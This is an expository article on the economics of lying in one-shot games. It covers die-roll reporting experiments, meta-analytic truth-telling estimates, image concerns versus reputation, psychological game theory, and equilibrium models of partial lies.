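# Social image and honest reporting in one-shot games

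## Why is it surprising that people report honestly when no one can check?

In the economics of lying, social image is what other people believe about a person's honesty. Economists and psychologists became interested in it because people in their experiments often report the truth, or lie by less than they could, even when no one can find out and they will never meet the other side again. Game theorists call such an encounter a one-shot game. Because there is no later round, the hope of future business cannot explain the honesty. One explanation is that people mind being thought liars even when nothing further depends on it. Another is that they dislike lying itself, whether or not anyone is looking.

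### The die-roll task

Fischbacher and Föllmi-Heusi introduced the task in *Lies in Disguise* (2008; journal version 2013). They ran it in Zurich between 2004 and 2007, as a ten-minute addition to the end of other experiments. Each participant rolled a die in private and typed the first roll into a computer. A 1 paid one Swiss franc (about 80 US cents at the time), a 2 paid two, and so on up to five francs for a 5, but a 6 paid nothing. The experimenters stayed out of the room and asked participants to roll again to check that the die was fair, so that even someone who glanced at the table could not tell what the first roll had been.

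The true outcome is the state *i*, the participant's claim is the report *j*, and *v<sub>j</sub>* is the payoff from reporting *j*. From here on, we refer to outcomes by their payoffs, so "a 0" means a rolled six. Someone who cares only about money picks the report with the highest *v<sub>j</sub>*, whatever the state, so the standard prediction is that everyone reports a 5.

A maximal lie is a false report of the highest-paying outcome. A partial lie is a false report that pays more than the truth but less than the maximum, such as claiming 3 francs for a roll worth 1.

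### Counting lies without catching liars

No single report in this task can prove that someone lied, since about one in six honest people rolls a 5. But if everyone is honest, the reports from a large group should roughly match the known odds of a fair die.

Among 600 people, about 100 should roll each number. Suppose that 40 report a 0 and 210 report a 5. Nobody gains by falsely reporting a 0, which pays nothing, so the 40 are presumably honest, and the other 60 who rolled a 0 must have lied. If honest people are equally common among those who rolled the other numbers, 40 percent of the whole group would tell the truth whatever they rolled.

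There are 110 more reports of 5, the highest report, than chance would give. These come from the 500 people who rolled something lower, so 22 percent of them lied to report a 5. The same share of the 100 who did roll a 5 would have lied if they had needed to, which makes about 132 people in all. At most, this is the number of pure income maximizers, because some of the 110 may be people who would report a 4 as a 5 but would never report a 0 as a 5.

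The invented numbers are close to the real ones. These are the reports of the 389 people who took part in the Zurich baseline for the first time:

| Payoff reported (francs) | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of reports | 6.4% | 7.2% | 11.6% | 12.6% | 27.2% | 35.0% |
| Share if everyone were honest | 16.7% | 16.7% | 16.7% | 16.7% | 16.7% | 16.7% |

By the same arithmetic, Fischbacher and Föllmi-Heusi estimate that about 39 percent of people are honest, at most 22 percent maximize their income (their summary rounds this to "about 20"), and about another 20 percent are partial liars. The surplus of reported 4s and 5s alone implies that at least 29 percent of people reported falsely.

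The 39 percent estimate is imprecise because it depends entirely on how many people reported a 0. In Zurich, 25 people did, where chance would give 65, and with sampling error the true figure could be anywhere from roughly 24 to 53 percent. Estimates from smaller groups vary more. In one set of Zurich sessions, 2 of 79 people reported a 0 at the normal stakes and 9 of 80 did at triple stakes, which would imply that 15 percent were honest in the first group and 68 percent in the second. Joe Simmons, Leif Nelson and Uri Simonsohn (2023) describe a worse case in *Meaningless Means #3*, a post on the blog Data Colada. A 2019 meta-analysis had scored a group of 60 German students as 100 percent dishonest because none of them reported the lowest outcome, though honest reporting would have produced only about four such reports.

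### Ninety studies on one scale

An average over all the reports is a steadier measure. Abeler, Nosenzo and Raymond (2019), in *Preferences for Truth-telling*, used one to pool 90 studies with 44,390 participants in 47 countries. Some of the studies used dice and others coins, so the three economists converted every report to a common scale, on which the worst-paid outcome counts as −1 and the best-paid as +1. A group that tells the truth averages 0. With evenly spaced payoffs,

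standardized report = (average payoff reported − average honest payoff) ÷ (highest payoff − average honest payoff).

The Zurich participants claimed 3.52 francs on average. An honest group would average 2.50 francs and a group of maximal liars 5, so the participants' score is 1.02 ÷ 2.50, or about 0.41. The average score across all the studies is 0.234, which means people take a little under a quarter of what lying could earn them. Country averages vary, but even the highest are only around 0.5.

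Researchers still use these figures. *The science of honesty* (Shalvi, Levine and colleagues, 2025), a long review, relies on the same meta-study, and *Lies, Labels, and Mechanisms* (2026) repeats the estimate that people forgo about three-quarters of the possible gain.

An average of 0.234 could also arise if 23.4 percent of people always lied maximally and everyone else always told the truth. Researchers can test this explanation by having the same person report many times. In experiments with repeated coin flips, Abeler and colleagues found that fewer than 1 participant in 20 claimed the winning side every time, far too few for this explanation to hold.

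The other check is the distribution of reports. In almost every die experiment, some people report each outcome, including the one that pays least, and better-paid outcomes generally get more reports. In nearly all the experiments, people report the second-best outcome more than one-sixth of the time, which could not happen if everyone either told the truth or claimed the highest payoff. The distribution also changes little when the payoffs increase.

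That last result surprised many people, but the evidence on large sums is thin. The largest gain on offer ranged from a few cents to $50 and averaged only about $4.50. The limited evidence on larger sums is consistent with the result. Shalvi and colleagues cite an experiment in which a significant share of people turned down €150 for a single lie. *On the robustness of monetary stakes and lying* (2026) used the die-roll task with a broader online sample in the United Kingdom and also found that the amount of money made little difference.

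People may care about money even if the size of the prize does not change how much they lie. Kajackaite and Gneezy (2017), in *Incentives and Cheating*, suggest that participants may doubt that the roll is private, and that a bigger prize may make them both more tempted to lie and more worried about exposure. These two effects could cancel out. Fear of hidden cameras is probably not the main explanation, however, since people who reported by telephone or online, from places no experimenter could watch, lied about as much as people in laboratories.

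The effect of experience is less clear. Across the pooled experiments, reports hardly change from one round to the next. But among 111 people who happened to attend two separate Zurich sessions, the share who claimed a 4 or a 5 rose from 52 to 77 percent, though a quarter of the group still reported a 4 on the second visit. Time to think or talk to others may matter more than practice within a single session.

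### Why the fours matter

The surplus of 4s is the central clue, because the simplest theory of honesty predicts that there should be none. Suppose that lying carries a direct lying cost *t*, a discomfort that does not depend on what anyone else believes and is the same for every lie. Telling the truth then earns *v<sub>i</sub>* and lying earns *v<sub>j</sub>* − *t*. Since *t* is the same for a false 4 as for a false 5, a liar has no reason to stop at 4. Someone whose cost is 2.5 francs would claim a 5 after rolling a 0, 1 or 2, and tell the truth otherwise.

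If *t* varies from person to person, this model fits the results fairly well. It predicts both honest people and maximal liars, and it predicts fewer low reports than middling ones. But in the model, only people who rolled a 4 report one, so the share of 4s cannot exceed 16.7 percent. In Zurich it was 27.2 percent. Khalmetski and Sliwka (2017), in *Disguising Lies*, call this kind of over-reporting the main empirical puzzle of the experiment.

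An obvious fix is to assume that the cost of lying is convex, meaning that each further step away from the truth hurts more than the step before. Suppose the cost in francs is a quarter of the square of the amount gained. Someone who rolls a 0 then nets 0.75 francs by claiming a 1, 1 franc by claiming a 2 and 0.75 francs by claiming a 3, while claiming a 5 brings a net loss. The best choice is to claim a 2. By the same reasoning, someone who rolls a 1 would claim a 3, someone who rolls a 2 would claim a 4, and anyone who rolls higher would claim a 5.

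A convex cost of lying therefore produces partial lies even without an audience. This particular cost does not produce more 4s than honest reporting would, because only people who rolled a 2 report a 4, and they are one-sixth of the group. Fischbacher and Föllmi-Heusi argue that this limit holds generally when the cost depends only on the money gained, because people then raise their reports by a fixed amount and the excess reports are all 5s.

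A different convex cost avoids this limit by depending on the size of a lie relative to the largest lie the scale leaves room for. In the Zurich task this relative size is (*j* − *i*) ÷ (6 − *i*), so claiming a 3 on a roll worth 1 is a lie of two-fifths. An extreme form of convexity would be a person who tells lies of up to two-thirds but no larger. After a 0, 1 or 2, this person could falsely claim a 4 but not a 5. After a 3 or a 4, they could claim a 5. Half of their reports would be 4s, purely because of a private rule about how much to lie.

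Partial lies therefore suggest a concern for image but don't prove one. The rule in the example does look contrived, and Fischbacher and Föllmi-Heusi ask why discomfort should depend on the relative size of a lie. They suggest that people expect high reports to look suspicious and dislike appearing to be liars. On that reading, the convex cost is shorthand for an image concern.

The image concern needs an audience, meaning whoever sees the report and forms a belief about whether it is honest. The audience, usually the experimenter in laboratory studies, need not act on that belief. Let *ρ<sub>j</sub>* be the probability that the audience assigns to report *j* being honest. The image cost is the disutility of being thought dishonest given that report. It is often written as *α*(1 − *ρ<sub>j</sub>*), where the image weight *α* measures how much the person cares about being thought dishonest.

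A Bayesian audience calculates *ρ<sub>j</sub>* by dividing the honest reports of *j* by all reports of *j*. Even if everyone in Zurich who rolled a 5 said so, only 16.7 of every 35.0 reports of 5 would be honest, so *ρ*<sub>5</sub> is at most 0.48. The same calculation gives at most 0.61 for a 4. A report of 0 is almost certainly honest. If the true values are close to these upper limits, a liar who claims a 4 instead of a 5 gives up one franc but makes a somewhat more believable report.

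Ordinary people seem to see it much the same way. When the Zurich researchers paid 41 newcomers to guess what others had reported, the average guess was 28.2 percent for the 5 and 16.8 percent for the 4, which is almost exactly how common a 4 would be if no one had lied about it.

Some people may have reported a 4 for reasons unrelated to honesty. The same researchers let 34 people take any whole amount from 0 to 5 francs without reporting a die roll, so these people had nothing to lie about. Four took 4 francs and one took 1 franc. These numbers are small, but a wish not to look greedy, or not to be greedy, could explain part of the surplus of 4s.

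Fischbacher and Föllmi-Heusi still found a surplus of 4s when they could not tell who had reported what, which is some evidence against the idea that participants worried about the experimenter's opinion of them. But later experiments gave evidence against a purely private cost of lying. Abeler and colleagues found that people lied more when the best outcome was likelier to begin with, and reported differently when the experimenter could see the roll. Khalmetski and Sliwka point out that non-linear costs may fit some of the patterns in the die-roll data, but a cost that depends only on the true outcome and the report would give people no reason to do either.

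## How does caring about one's image differ from protecting a reputation?

Being thought honest is often useful. Customers return to a mechanic they trust, and lenders offer better terms to people who have repaid before. A dynamic reputation is a belief others hold about a person that is valuable because it changes how they treat that person later. Someone with an image concern cares about the belief itself, even if it doesn't affect how others treat them.

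Suppose a mechanic finds that a customer's brakes are fine. Falsely recommending new brake pads would earn an extra $20 (*g*) but might lose the customer's future business. If the customer would otherwise have come back, which has probability *δ*, the lie costs the mechanic an average of $100 (*L*), allowing for the chance that the customer never finds out. A mechanic who cares only about money lies if *g* is greater than *δL*. With a regular customer, *δ* is 0.9, so the lie costs $90 on average and the mechanic tells the truth. With a tourist driving home across the country, *δ* is 0, so the lie costs nothing and the mechanic lies.

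Now suppose the mechanic also dislikes being thought a liar. Customers always believe a mechanic who says the brakes are fine, but they see only a 60 percent chance that a recommendation of new pads is honest. If the image weight *α* is $60, recommending the pads has an image cost of 60 × (1 − 0.6), or $24. That is more than the $20 gain, so even the tourist hears the truth. With a direct lying cost *t* as well, someone who sees state *i* gains by falsely reporting *j* only if

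*g* > *δL* + *t* + *α*(*ρ<sub>i</sub>* − *ρ<sub>j</sub>*).

Only *δL* depends on the future, and it can be zero even when the two will certainly meet again. If this is the only garage for a hundred miles, the customer has to come back whatever they think of the mechanic, but the mechanic may still dislike being thought a cheat. Honest people also bear the image cost, since a mechanic who finds worn pads and says so arouses the same suspicion.

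### When a reputation is worth money

David Kreps and Robert Wilson's *Reputation and Imperfect Information* and Paul Milgrom and John Roberts's *Predation, Reputation, and Entry Deterrence*, both published in 1982, set out the standard theory of dynamic reputation. Both consider a chain store that faces possible competitors in one town after another. A price war in any single town costs the store more than sharing the market. If everyone knows this, the store has no reason to fight in the last town, so a price war in the town before it would deter nobody, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier town. But if competitors see even a small chance that the store likes fighting, an ordinary store can profit from an early price war because it keeps later competitors away. The store values a reputation for fierceness only for this deterrent effect, and it stops fighting when too few towns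 remain to justify the expense.

Joel Sobel applied similar reasoning to honesty in *A Theory of Credibility* (1985). In his model, someone repeatedly takes advice from a person who may be a friend with the same interests or an enemy with opposite ones. An enemy can gain by giving accurate advice for a while and saving the lie for a moment when a lot is at stake. Once the lie is discovered, the enemy has no credibility left. In the last round, an enemy has no reason to be honest because there are no later rounds in which credibility would be useful.

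In *The Way People Lie in Markets*, Tergiman and Villeval (2021; journal version 2023) examined what people do when a reputation has this kind of value. In their laboratory in Lyon, a "project manager" privately saw three cards, each with an even chance of showing a star. The manager told an investor how many stars there were, truthfully or not, and the investor decided whether to invest 100 tokens. The computer then showed both of them one of the cards at random. An investor who had invested ended up with 300 tokens if the card had a star and 30 if it was blank. The manager received 230 tokens if the investor invested and 30 otherwise, whichever card came up.

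The card exposes some lies but not others. If a manager announces three stars and a blank card appears, the investor knows the announcement was false. But either kind of card is consistent with two stars, so a manager who falsely announces two can always deny having lied.

In one version, 84 participants changed partners at random every round. In the other, 78 participants kept the same partner throughout. The table shows how often managers told each kind of lie when their cards allowed it, leaving out the few managers who never lied:

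| Lie | Chance that the card exposes it | New partner each round | Same partner throughout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Announcing three stars with none | 100% | 27.9% | 1.4% |
| Announcing three stars with one | 67% | 30.7% | 2.5% |
| Announcing three stars with two | 33% | 41.5% | 16.7% |
| Any lie that the card cannot expose | 0% | 52.1% | 46.7% |

Keeping the same partner almost eliminated the riskiest lies, but it made no statistically significant difference to the deniable ones. Of the managers with a fixed partner, 47.4 percent announced three stars only when they had them and otherwise told only deniable lies, compared with 8.6 percent of those who changed partners.

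The investors' behavior explains why. With a fixed partner, only 16 percent invested in the round after they caught a lie, compared with 63 percent after a blank card that exposed no lie. Investors who punished a lie by refusing to invest gave up expected earnings, since an investor who knew nothing about the cards could expect 165 tokens from investing and only 100 from holding back. When partners changed every round, 53.5 percent invested after catching a lie. Among managers with a fixed partner, those who kept to deniable lies averaged 202.6 tokens a round, while the other liars averaged 172.1.

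*δL* would predict this, since the expected loss is large for a lie that the card will probably expose and close to zero for one that it can't. A concern for image need not depend on whether the lie can be exposed. An investor who hears "two stars" round after round may become suspicious without ever catching a lie, and someone who cares about their image would mind the suspicion.

Some honesty remained when partners changed every round. Managers who saw no stars admitted it about 30 percent of the time, although a lie could have earned them another 200 tokens. They may have cared about their image, disliked lying, or not wanted to cost the investor 70 tokens. A known last round with a fixed partner would have helped narrow this down, because managers would have had the same audience but no later rounds in which their reputation could matter. Tergiman and Villeval told participants only that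 there would be between 20 and 40 rounds (there were 27), so that behavior would not change near the end.

### Putting the audience's belief into the payoff

Ordinary game theory cannot represent an image cost, because it assigns each player a payoff based on how the game ends, and an ending includes what people did but not what they think. If the tourist pays for the brake pads and drives away, the mechanic's payoff is the same whether the tourist is grateful or disgusted.

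In a psychological game, a player's utility depends on beliefs as well as on actions and outcomes. John Geanakoplos, David Pearce and Ennio Stacchetti developed the idea in *Psychological Games and Sequential Rationality* (1989). Battigalli and Dufwenberg (2009), in *Dynamic psychological games*, illustrate it with a taxi passenger who feels guilty about tipping less than the driver expects. Suppose each missing dollar causes $2 worth of guilt, and the passenger thinks the driver expects $5. A $3 tip then leaves the passenger $7 worse off, $3 in money and $4 in guilt, while a $5 tip leaves them only $5 worse off. The passenger therefore tips what they think the driver expects. If they thought the driver expected $2, they would tip $2, even though the available tips and the money each player would receive from them would be the same.

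The 1989 theory can handle this passenger because it lets utility depend on a player's own beliefs at the start of the game, including beliefs about what others believe. An image concern doesn't fit because the relevant belief is the audience's, and it forms only after the audience has seen the report. A belief settled before the game begins cannot make one report more attractive than another.

Battigalli and Dufwenberg's framework removes both restrictions by letting a player's utility depend on other people's beliefs and on beliefs that change during play. Martin Dufwenberg Jr. and Martin Dufwenberg Sr. (2016) note in *Lies in Disguise – A Theoretical Analysis of Cheating* that their model of people who dislike being thought of as cheats needs both extensions.

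Updated beliefs can also matter for guilt. In another of Battigalli and Dufwenberg's examples, Ann decides whether to trust Bob with some money. If she does, Bob either shares it or grabs it. Sharing gives him a payoff of 2. Grabbing gives him 4, minus 5 times the probability he thinks Ann assigned to his sharing. Before Ann moves, Bob may think that she expects little of him. But trusting him makes sense for her only if she thinks he is at least as likely to share as not. If she trusts him, Bob can infer that she assigned a probability of at least 1/2 to his sharing. His payoff from grabbing is then at most 1.5, so he shares.

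Guilt about disappointing someone is not an image concern, because it depends on what the other person expected rather than on what they conclude afterwards. Battigalli (2020) points out in *Deception and Image Concerns*, a set of lecture slides, that this guilt can't explain honesty when nobody else's payoff depends on the report.

### From useful honesty to esteem

Economists wrote about the wish to be well thought of before they had a general theory of it. George Akerlof's *Loyalty Filters* (1983) argues that parents who want their children to do well have a reason to raise them to be honest, because people who seem honest get better opportunities and the easiest way to seem honest is often to be honest. The benefit comes from how others later treat the child, but the child may grow up to value honesty for its own sake.

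In *A Theory of Conformity* (1994), B. Douglas Bernheim made esteem part of the payoff. Battigalli and Dufwenberg (2020), in *Belief-Dependent Motivations and Psychological Game Theory*, give a simple version in which people choose how brightly to dress. Tastes are spread evenly from 0 to 2, and the fashionable taste is 1. Each person loses the square of the gap between the brightness they like and the brightness they wear, plus the square of the gap between 1 and the taste that others attribute to them.

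Suppose someone likes 0.2 but everyone wears 1. Wearing 1 causes this person discomfort of 0.8 squared, or 0.64, but no loss of esteem, because the average taste among people who wear 1 is also 1. Wearing 0.2 would be comfortable, but if observers assume that anyone who breaks the norm has an extreme taste of 0 or 2, this person would lose a full point of esteem. That loss is larger than the discomfort, so this person conforms.

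If everyone will learn everyone else's true taste afterwards, clothes can't change what anyone ends up thinking. The same person loses 0.64 in esteem whatever they wear, so they may as well wear 0.2. Battigalli and Dufwenberg stress in the survey that information arriving after the last move can affect choices in a psychological game. It can't in an ordinary game, because no payoff depends on it.

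Roland Bénabou and Jean Tirole's *Incentives and Prosocial Behavior* (2006) models good deeds rather than conformity. In their model, people differ in how much they care about doing good and about money, and observers try to infer both from what they do. Someone who cares little about others may still give blood to look generous. Paying donors can reduce donations, because observers can no longer tell whether donors came to help or to earn money. As in Bernheim's model, the belief that matters is about what a person is like rather than whether they did a particular thing.

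### Hiding behind chance

Andreoni and Bernheim (2009), in *Social Image and the 50–50 Norm*, tested an image model with the dictator game, in which one person divides a sum of money and the other must accept the split. Typically, 20 to 30 percent of people give away exactly half, while few give just under half. A love of fairness does not easily explain this pattern, because keeping a few cents more than half makes the outcome barely less fair, so even a fair-minded person should usually keep a little extra.

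Andreoni and Bernheim's explanation is that people also want to look fair. Giving more makes a person look fairer, but only up to half, since a larger gift makes the division unequal again. People who want to distinguish themselves from the less fair-minded therefore gain nothing by going above half, and many of them give exactly half. Giving slightly less would save them very little money and separate them from the group that looks fairest.

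To test this, they gave dictators a way to hide their choices. In each of 59 pairs of students at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, one student, the dictator, decided how to divide $20 with the other. With a known probability, a random division replaced the dictator's choice and gave the recipient either a small fixed amount or $20 minus that amount, with equal odds. The small amount was $0 for 30 of the pairs and $1 for the other 29. At the end, everyone in the room learned who the dictators were and how much their partners had received, but not whether the dictator had chosen that amount or it had been set at random.

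Each dictator faced four probabilities of being overridden: 0, 25, 50 and 75 percent. They chose only when they knew their choice would count, so the money at stake was always the same. The probability affected only what the audience could infer from a small gift.

When chance could never intervene, 69 percent of the dictators in the $1 group gave half and one person (3 percent) gave $1. When chance intervened 75 percent of the time, 34 percent gave half and 48 percent gave $1. In the $0 group, 57 percent gave half and 30 percent gave nothing when chance could not intervene. As the probability of intervention rose, fewer in this group gave half and more gave nothing, but nobody gave $1 at any probability. Most of the change in both groups came between 0 and 50 percent, and the increase from 50 to 75 percent made no statistically significant difference.

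The $1 gifts are hard to explain unless people cared about their audience. A selfish person would rather keep the dollar, and a fair-minded person has no reason to match the amount that chance might have chosen. Some people apparently didn't care about the audience, since 10 percent of the $1 group still gave nothing when chance intervened most often.

This is good evidence that image matters even when the recipient cannot respond within the game, though the choice is about generosity rather than honesty. It is weaker evidence that people care about image for its own sake, because the dictators' names and outcomes became public in a room of students from the same university, who might meet again. Andreoni and Bernheim say they did not need to separate an intrinsic concern for the audience's reaction from a concern about later social contact. They also mention an earlier experiment by Iris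 Bohnet and Bruno Frey, whose participants were all taking the same course. No dictator kept everything when dictators and recipients knew who the others were. Classmates have more reason to worry about future contact, but they may also care more about each other's opinions.

### Is an image concern just a learned habit?

Most people live among others who remember how they behaved. Someone who has learned that looking dishonest harms them later might keep avoiding it in a laboratory, where it has no later consequences. On this view, *α* is left over from *δL*, and the image model is only shorthand for habits that people learned in repeated encounters. Andreoni and Bernheim accept that their dictators' wish to look fair could come from concerns about later interactions.

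How damaging this is depends on what people have learned. Some participants may not believe the encounter is one-shot. They are protecting a dynamic reputation, perhaps by mistake, and should lie more if the experimenter can convince them there will be no later meeting. Other participants may follow a rule such as "don't look greedy" without thinking about whether it applies, and they should follow it less as they gain experience. The die-roll evidence on experience is mixed. Reports hardly changed over repeated rounds, but people who returned for a second session in Zurich claimed more.

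A fixed rule also doesn't easily explain the $1 gifts. Few people have probably had much practice hiding behind a random device that sometimes gives away a dollar, yet many dictators did so. They might have a more flexible habit of asking how each choice will look to others, but that is very close to an image concern.

Upbringing may also leave people with a real dislike of being thought dishonest, as in Akerlof's account. The objection would then be right about where the concern comes from, but the image model would still describe the choice correctly, because people would be acting on that dislike. No experiment on a single choice could distinguish a learned dislike from an inborn one if both were equally strong.

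Experiments can do more to separate image from dynamic reputation, most directly by changing the horizon. If two people interact for many rounds and both know which round is the last, any extra lying in that round indicates how much the future was worth to them. The remaining honesty need not come from image, however, because the direct lying cost *t* still applies in the last round.

If the reporter and the audience will never meet again, changing what the audience knows can isolate image concerns. Suppose the audience will learn the true state after the report. Someone who has only a direct lying cost, or who cares only about a dynamic reputation, has no reason to change their report, but someone with an image concern does, as in the clothing example. If the two might meet again, the test no longer works, because a better-informed audience can also punish more accurately, as the investors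 in Lyon did.

The effect of anonymity is harder to interpret. A double-blind procedure prevents anyone, including the experimenter, from linking a report to the person who made it. This rules out later punishment but also removes much of the reason to care what the audience thinks. If people lie more under such a procedure, either motive could be responsible, unless the comparison group also knew that they would never meet their audience again. Changing the size of the prize, *g*, doesn't separate the motives, because a larger prize more easily outweighs both a future loss and harm to one's image.

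## How does the wish not to be thought a liar change what people report?

If the reporter and the audience will never meet again, *δL* is zero. That leaves the money, the direct lying cost and the image. Someone who sees state *i* and falsely reports *j* gets a utility of

*v<sub>j</sub>* − *t* + *αρ<sub>j</sub>*,

while telling the truth gives them *v<sub>i</sub>* + *αρ<sub>i</sub>*. The image term here is a benefit of being believed instead of a cost of being doubted. Since *αρ<sub>j</sub>* is just *α* minus the image cost *α*(1 − *ρ<sub>j</sub>*), the switch adds the same amount to every option and changes no decision.

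By Bayes' rule, *ρ<sub>j</sub>* is still the honest share of all reports of *j*. The problem is circular, because the audience's beliefs depend on how much people lie, which in turn depends on what the audience will believe. Economists therefore look for an equilibrium, a pattern of reports in which nobody would do better by reporting something else and the audience's beliefs match what people do.

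### Why image alone cannot keep people honest

A concern for image discourages lying only because other people lie, so universal honesty is not an equilibrium if people care only about money and image. If everyone told the truth, the audience would believe every report. Someone who rolled a 0 could then claim a 5, collect five francs and still look honest. Only a direct cost of lying, *t*, could stop them, and Khalmetski and Sliwka prove that some people will lie if *t* is small enough for some of them.

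Abeler and colleagues show that image alone generally can't produce the mixture of honest and dishonest reports seen in the die-roll data. Without *t*, the utility of a report does not depend on what the person rolled, so a given person would make the same report after a 0 as after a 5. The people who claim a 5, or any other number, would then have rolled each number equally often, and only one-sixth of them would be telling the truth. Since every report would be equally suspicious, nobody would have a reason to claim less than a 5.

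There is one odd exception, in which everyone reports a 0 and the audience treats any other report as a certain lie. Claiming a 5 would then earn five francs but reduce the probability of being believed from one-sixth to zero, so people would keep reporting a 0 if *α* was at least 30 francs for all of them. In either case, everyone makes the same report, whereas people in real experiments make all six possible reports.

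The argument assumes that few people are exactly indifferent between two reports. If everyone had the same *α*, differences in credibility between reports could exactly offset the differences in pay. Everyone would then be indifferent and might as well tell the truth. Khalmetski and Sliwka examine something close to this case by giving everyone the same *α* and letting *t* shrink towards zero. Partial lies still occur, but almost nobody reports a 0 unless *α* is so large that people falsely claim every other number. Neither pattern fits the Zurich results, where some people did report a 0 and only 4s and 5s were reported more often than chance would predict.

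Perhaps only guilty people mind suspicion. An honest person who reports a 5 may not care that the audience has doubts, while a liar worries about being found out. The true roll then matters again, but Abeler and colleagues find that the model still fails without a direct lying cost. Suppose that only 1 person in 1,000 gets the low outcome. Even if all of these people lie, the audience has almost no reason to doubt a high report, so a liar has almost nothing to fear. The model therefore predicts that nobody will report the low outcome if it is rare enough.

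Dufwenberg and Dufwenberg also assume that people don't mind lying in itself, but the audience in their model judges how large a lie was, not just whether there was one.

### An example with two outcomes

Suppose people each draw a ticket in private, and reporting a high ticket pays $6 more than reporting a low one. Their direct lying costs are spread evenly from $0 to $10, and *α* is $5 for everyone. Let *q* be the share of people with low tickets who claim to have high ones.

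Nobody with a high ticket has a reason to claim a low one. That would be a downward lie, a false report that pays less than the truth, and it would give up $6 for an improvement in image worth at most $5. The audience therefore believes everyone who reports a low ticket. Someone who falsely reports a high ticket gains $6 and bears an image cost of 5(1 − *ρ*<sub>high</sub>), so they lie if *t* is less than the difference. Because the lying costs range evenly up to $10, the share of people with a cost below, say, $3 is 30 percent. This gives

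10*q* = 6 − 5(1 − *ρ*<sub>high</sub>).

If high tickets have probability *p*, Bayes' rule adds

*ρ*<sub>high</sub> = *p* ÷ (*p* + (1 − *p*)*q*).

With 1,000 people and a 10 percent chance of a high ticket, 100 would have high tickets and 900 would have low ones. If 60 percent of the 900 lied, only 100 of the 640 high reports would be honest. The image cost would be about $4.20, and only people with a *t* below $1.80 would still want to lie. But if only 18 percent lied, a high report would be more believable, and 29 percent would want to lie. Both equations hold when about 25 percent lie. That is about 227 people, and *ρ*<sub>high</sub> is then 0.31.

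When the chance of a high ticket is 60 percent, 600 people really have one. The same calculation gives 192 liars among the other 400, or 48 percent. A high report is now much easier to believe, although the money and people's aversion to lying are the same.

| Case | Chance that the audience thinks a liar is honest | Image cost of lying | Share of people with low tickets who lie |
|---|---|---|---|
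| No image concern (*α* = 0) | Irrelevant | $0 | 60% |
| High tickets are rare (10%) | 0.31 | $3.47 | 25% |
| High tickets are common (60%) | 0.76 | $1.21 | 48% |
| The audience sees the ticket | 0 | $5 | 10% |

If the audience sees every ticket, a liar bears the full image cost of $5 regardless of the odds, and lies only if *t* is below $1. Without an image concern, 60 percent lie whatever the odds are and whatever the audience sees. Experimenters can therefore look for an image concern by changing either the odds or what the audience sees.

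Lying also limits itself in this model. Each additional liar makes a high report less believable, which discourages the next person.

### Which lies do people tell?

When only two outcomes are possible, every lie is as large as it can be. With more outcomes, people can also tell partial lies, which overstate the outcome without claiming the maximum. In *Lying Aversion and the Size of the Lie*, Gneezy, Kajackaite and Sobel (2018) find that partial lies appear when *α*, the weight people put on being thought honest, is large. They also find that some liars always claim the maximum, that liars only make reports at or above some cutoff, and that nobody reports less than the true outcome. Khalmetski and Sliwka independently reached similar results, using more restrictive assumptions that let them calculate the whole distribution of reports.

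The die-roll task shows why some liars must claim the highest-paying number, 5. If people falsely claimed 4s but never 5s, the audience would believe everyone who reported a 5. Liars would then switch from 4 to 5, because a 5 would both pay more and look better. By the same reasoning, if some people falsely claim a 3, others must falsely claim a 4 and a 5, which creates the cutoff.

Now suppose that every liar claims a 5. The audience would fully believe a 4, so someone who rolled a 0 could claim a 4, gain four francs and lose nothing in image. Anyone who rolled a 0 and has a *t* below four francs will therefore lie in some way. If half the population has a *t* that low, there is at least one false 5 for every two honest ones, and *ρ*<sub>5</sub> is at most two-thirds. A liar who switches from a 5 to a 4 gives up one franc but saves at least a third of *α* in image. If *α* is more than three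 francs, some liars will switch.

As they do, the 5 becomes more believable and the 4 less so. The switching stops when the two lies are equally attractive. If *N* is the best-paid outcome and *N* − 1 the next best, this happens when

*α*(*ρ*<sub>*N*−1</sub> − *ρ<sub>N</sub>*) = *v<sub>N</sub>* − *v*<sub>*N*−1</sub>.

The left side is the image advantage of the smaller claim, and the right side is the extra money from the larger one. If *α* is five francs and reporting a 5 pays one franc more than reporting a 4, the audience must be 20 percentage points more likely to believe a report of 4 than a report of 5.

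This also explains why nobody lies downward in the model. A person who rolled a 5 would do equally well in money and image by reporting a 4, but would also bear the direct lying cost. A person who rolled a 4 tells the truth for the same reason. All the liars rolled below the cutoff.

The equation holds when the direct cost of lying is the same for every lie. If each extra franc claimed adds *a* francs to that cost, the extra money from claiming a 5 is worth only 1 − *a* times as much. Khalmetski and Sliwka show that this kind of cost changes nothing essential as long as *a* is less than 1, because people behave exactly as if *α* and *t* were both multiplied by 1 ÷ (1 − *a*). If the cost rises less regularly, people who rolled a 0 and people who rolled a 2 may prefer different lies, and no single equation of this kind covers them all.

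### Calculating the full distribution

Khalmetski and Sliwka assume that everyone has the same *α* but that *t* varies from person to person. Let *w* be the money from a lie minus the loss of image it brings. In equilibrium, *w* must be the same for every false report that people make, since otherwise liars would switch to the reports with a higher *w*.

Someone who rolled a number below the cutoff lies if *t* is less than *w* − *v<sub>i</sub>*. People who rolled a 0 therefore lie most often, because they have the most to gain. At or above the cutoff, the probability that a report is honest is

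*ρ<sub>j</sub>* = 1 − (*v<sub>j</sub>* − *w*) ÷ *α*,

so each extra franc claimed reduces the audience's belief by 1 ÷ *α*. Everyone who really rolled one of these numbers reports it, so the share of reports of *j* is one-sixth divided by *ρ<sub>j</sub>*. Better-paid reports are less believable and more common.

The number of people who lie about a low roll must equal the number of false reports of higher numbers, and this determines *w*. If *w* were higher, more people would want to lie. But liars could receive a higher *w* only if the audience doubted them less, which would require fewer false reports. Only one value of *w* makes these two counts equal, so the model predicts a single distribution of reports.

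The theory does not predict who tells which lie, because only how many 4s and how many 5s are claimed matters to the audience. Liars might choose at random between the two numbers, or some might always claim a 4 and others always a 5.

To test the fit, Khalmetski and Sliwka chose the values of *α* and the lying costs that best matched the Zurich baseline. They assumed that lying costs follow the right-hand half of a bell curve centered on zero, so that small costs are the most common. The best fit has an *α* of 3.65 francs and a bell curve with a standard deviation of 2.96, which implies an average lying cost of about 2.4 francs. With these values, *w* works out at about 3.05 francs, and the cutoff is 4. The model then gives these shares:

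| Payoff reported (francs) | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zurich baseline | 6.4% | 7.2% | 11.6% | 12.6% | 27.2% | 35.0% |
| Model | 5.0% | 8.1% | 12.0% | 16.4% | 22.5% | 35.8% |

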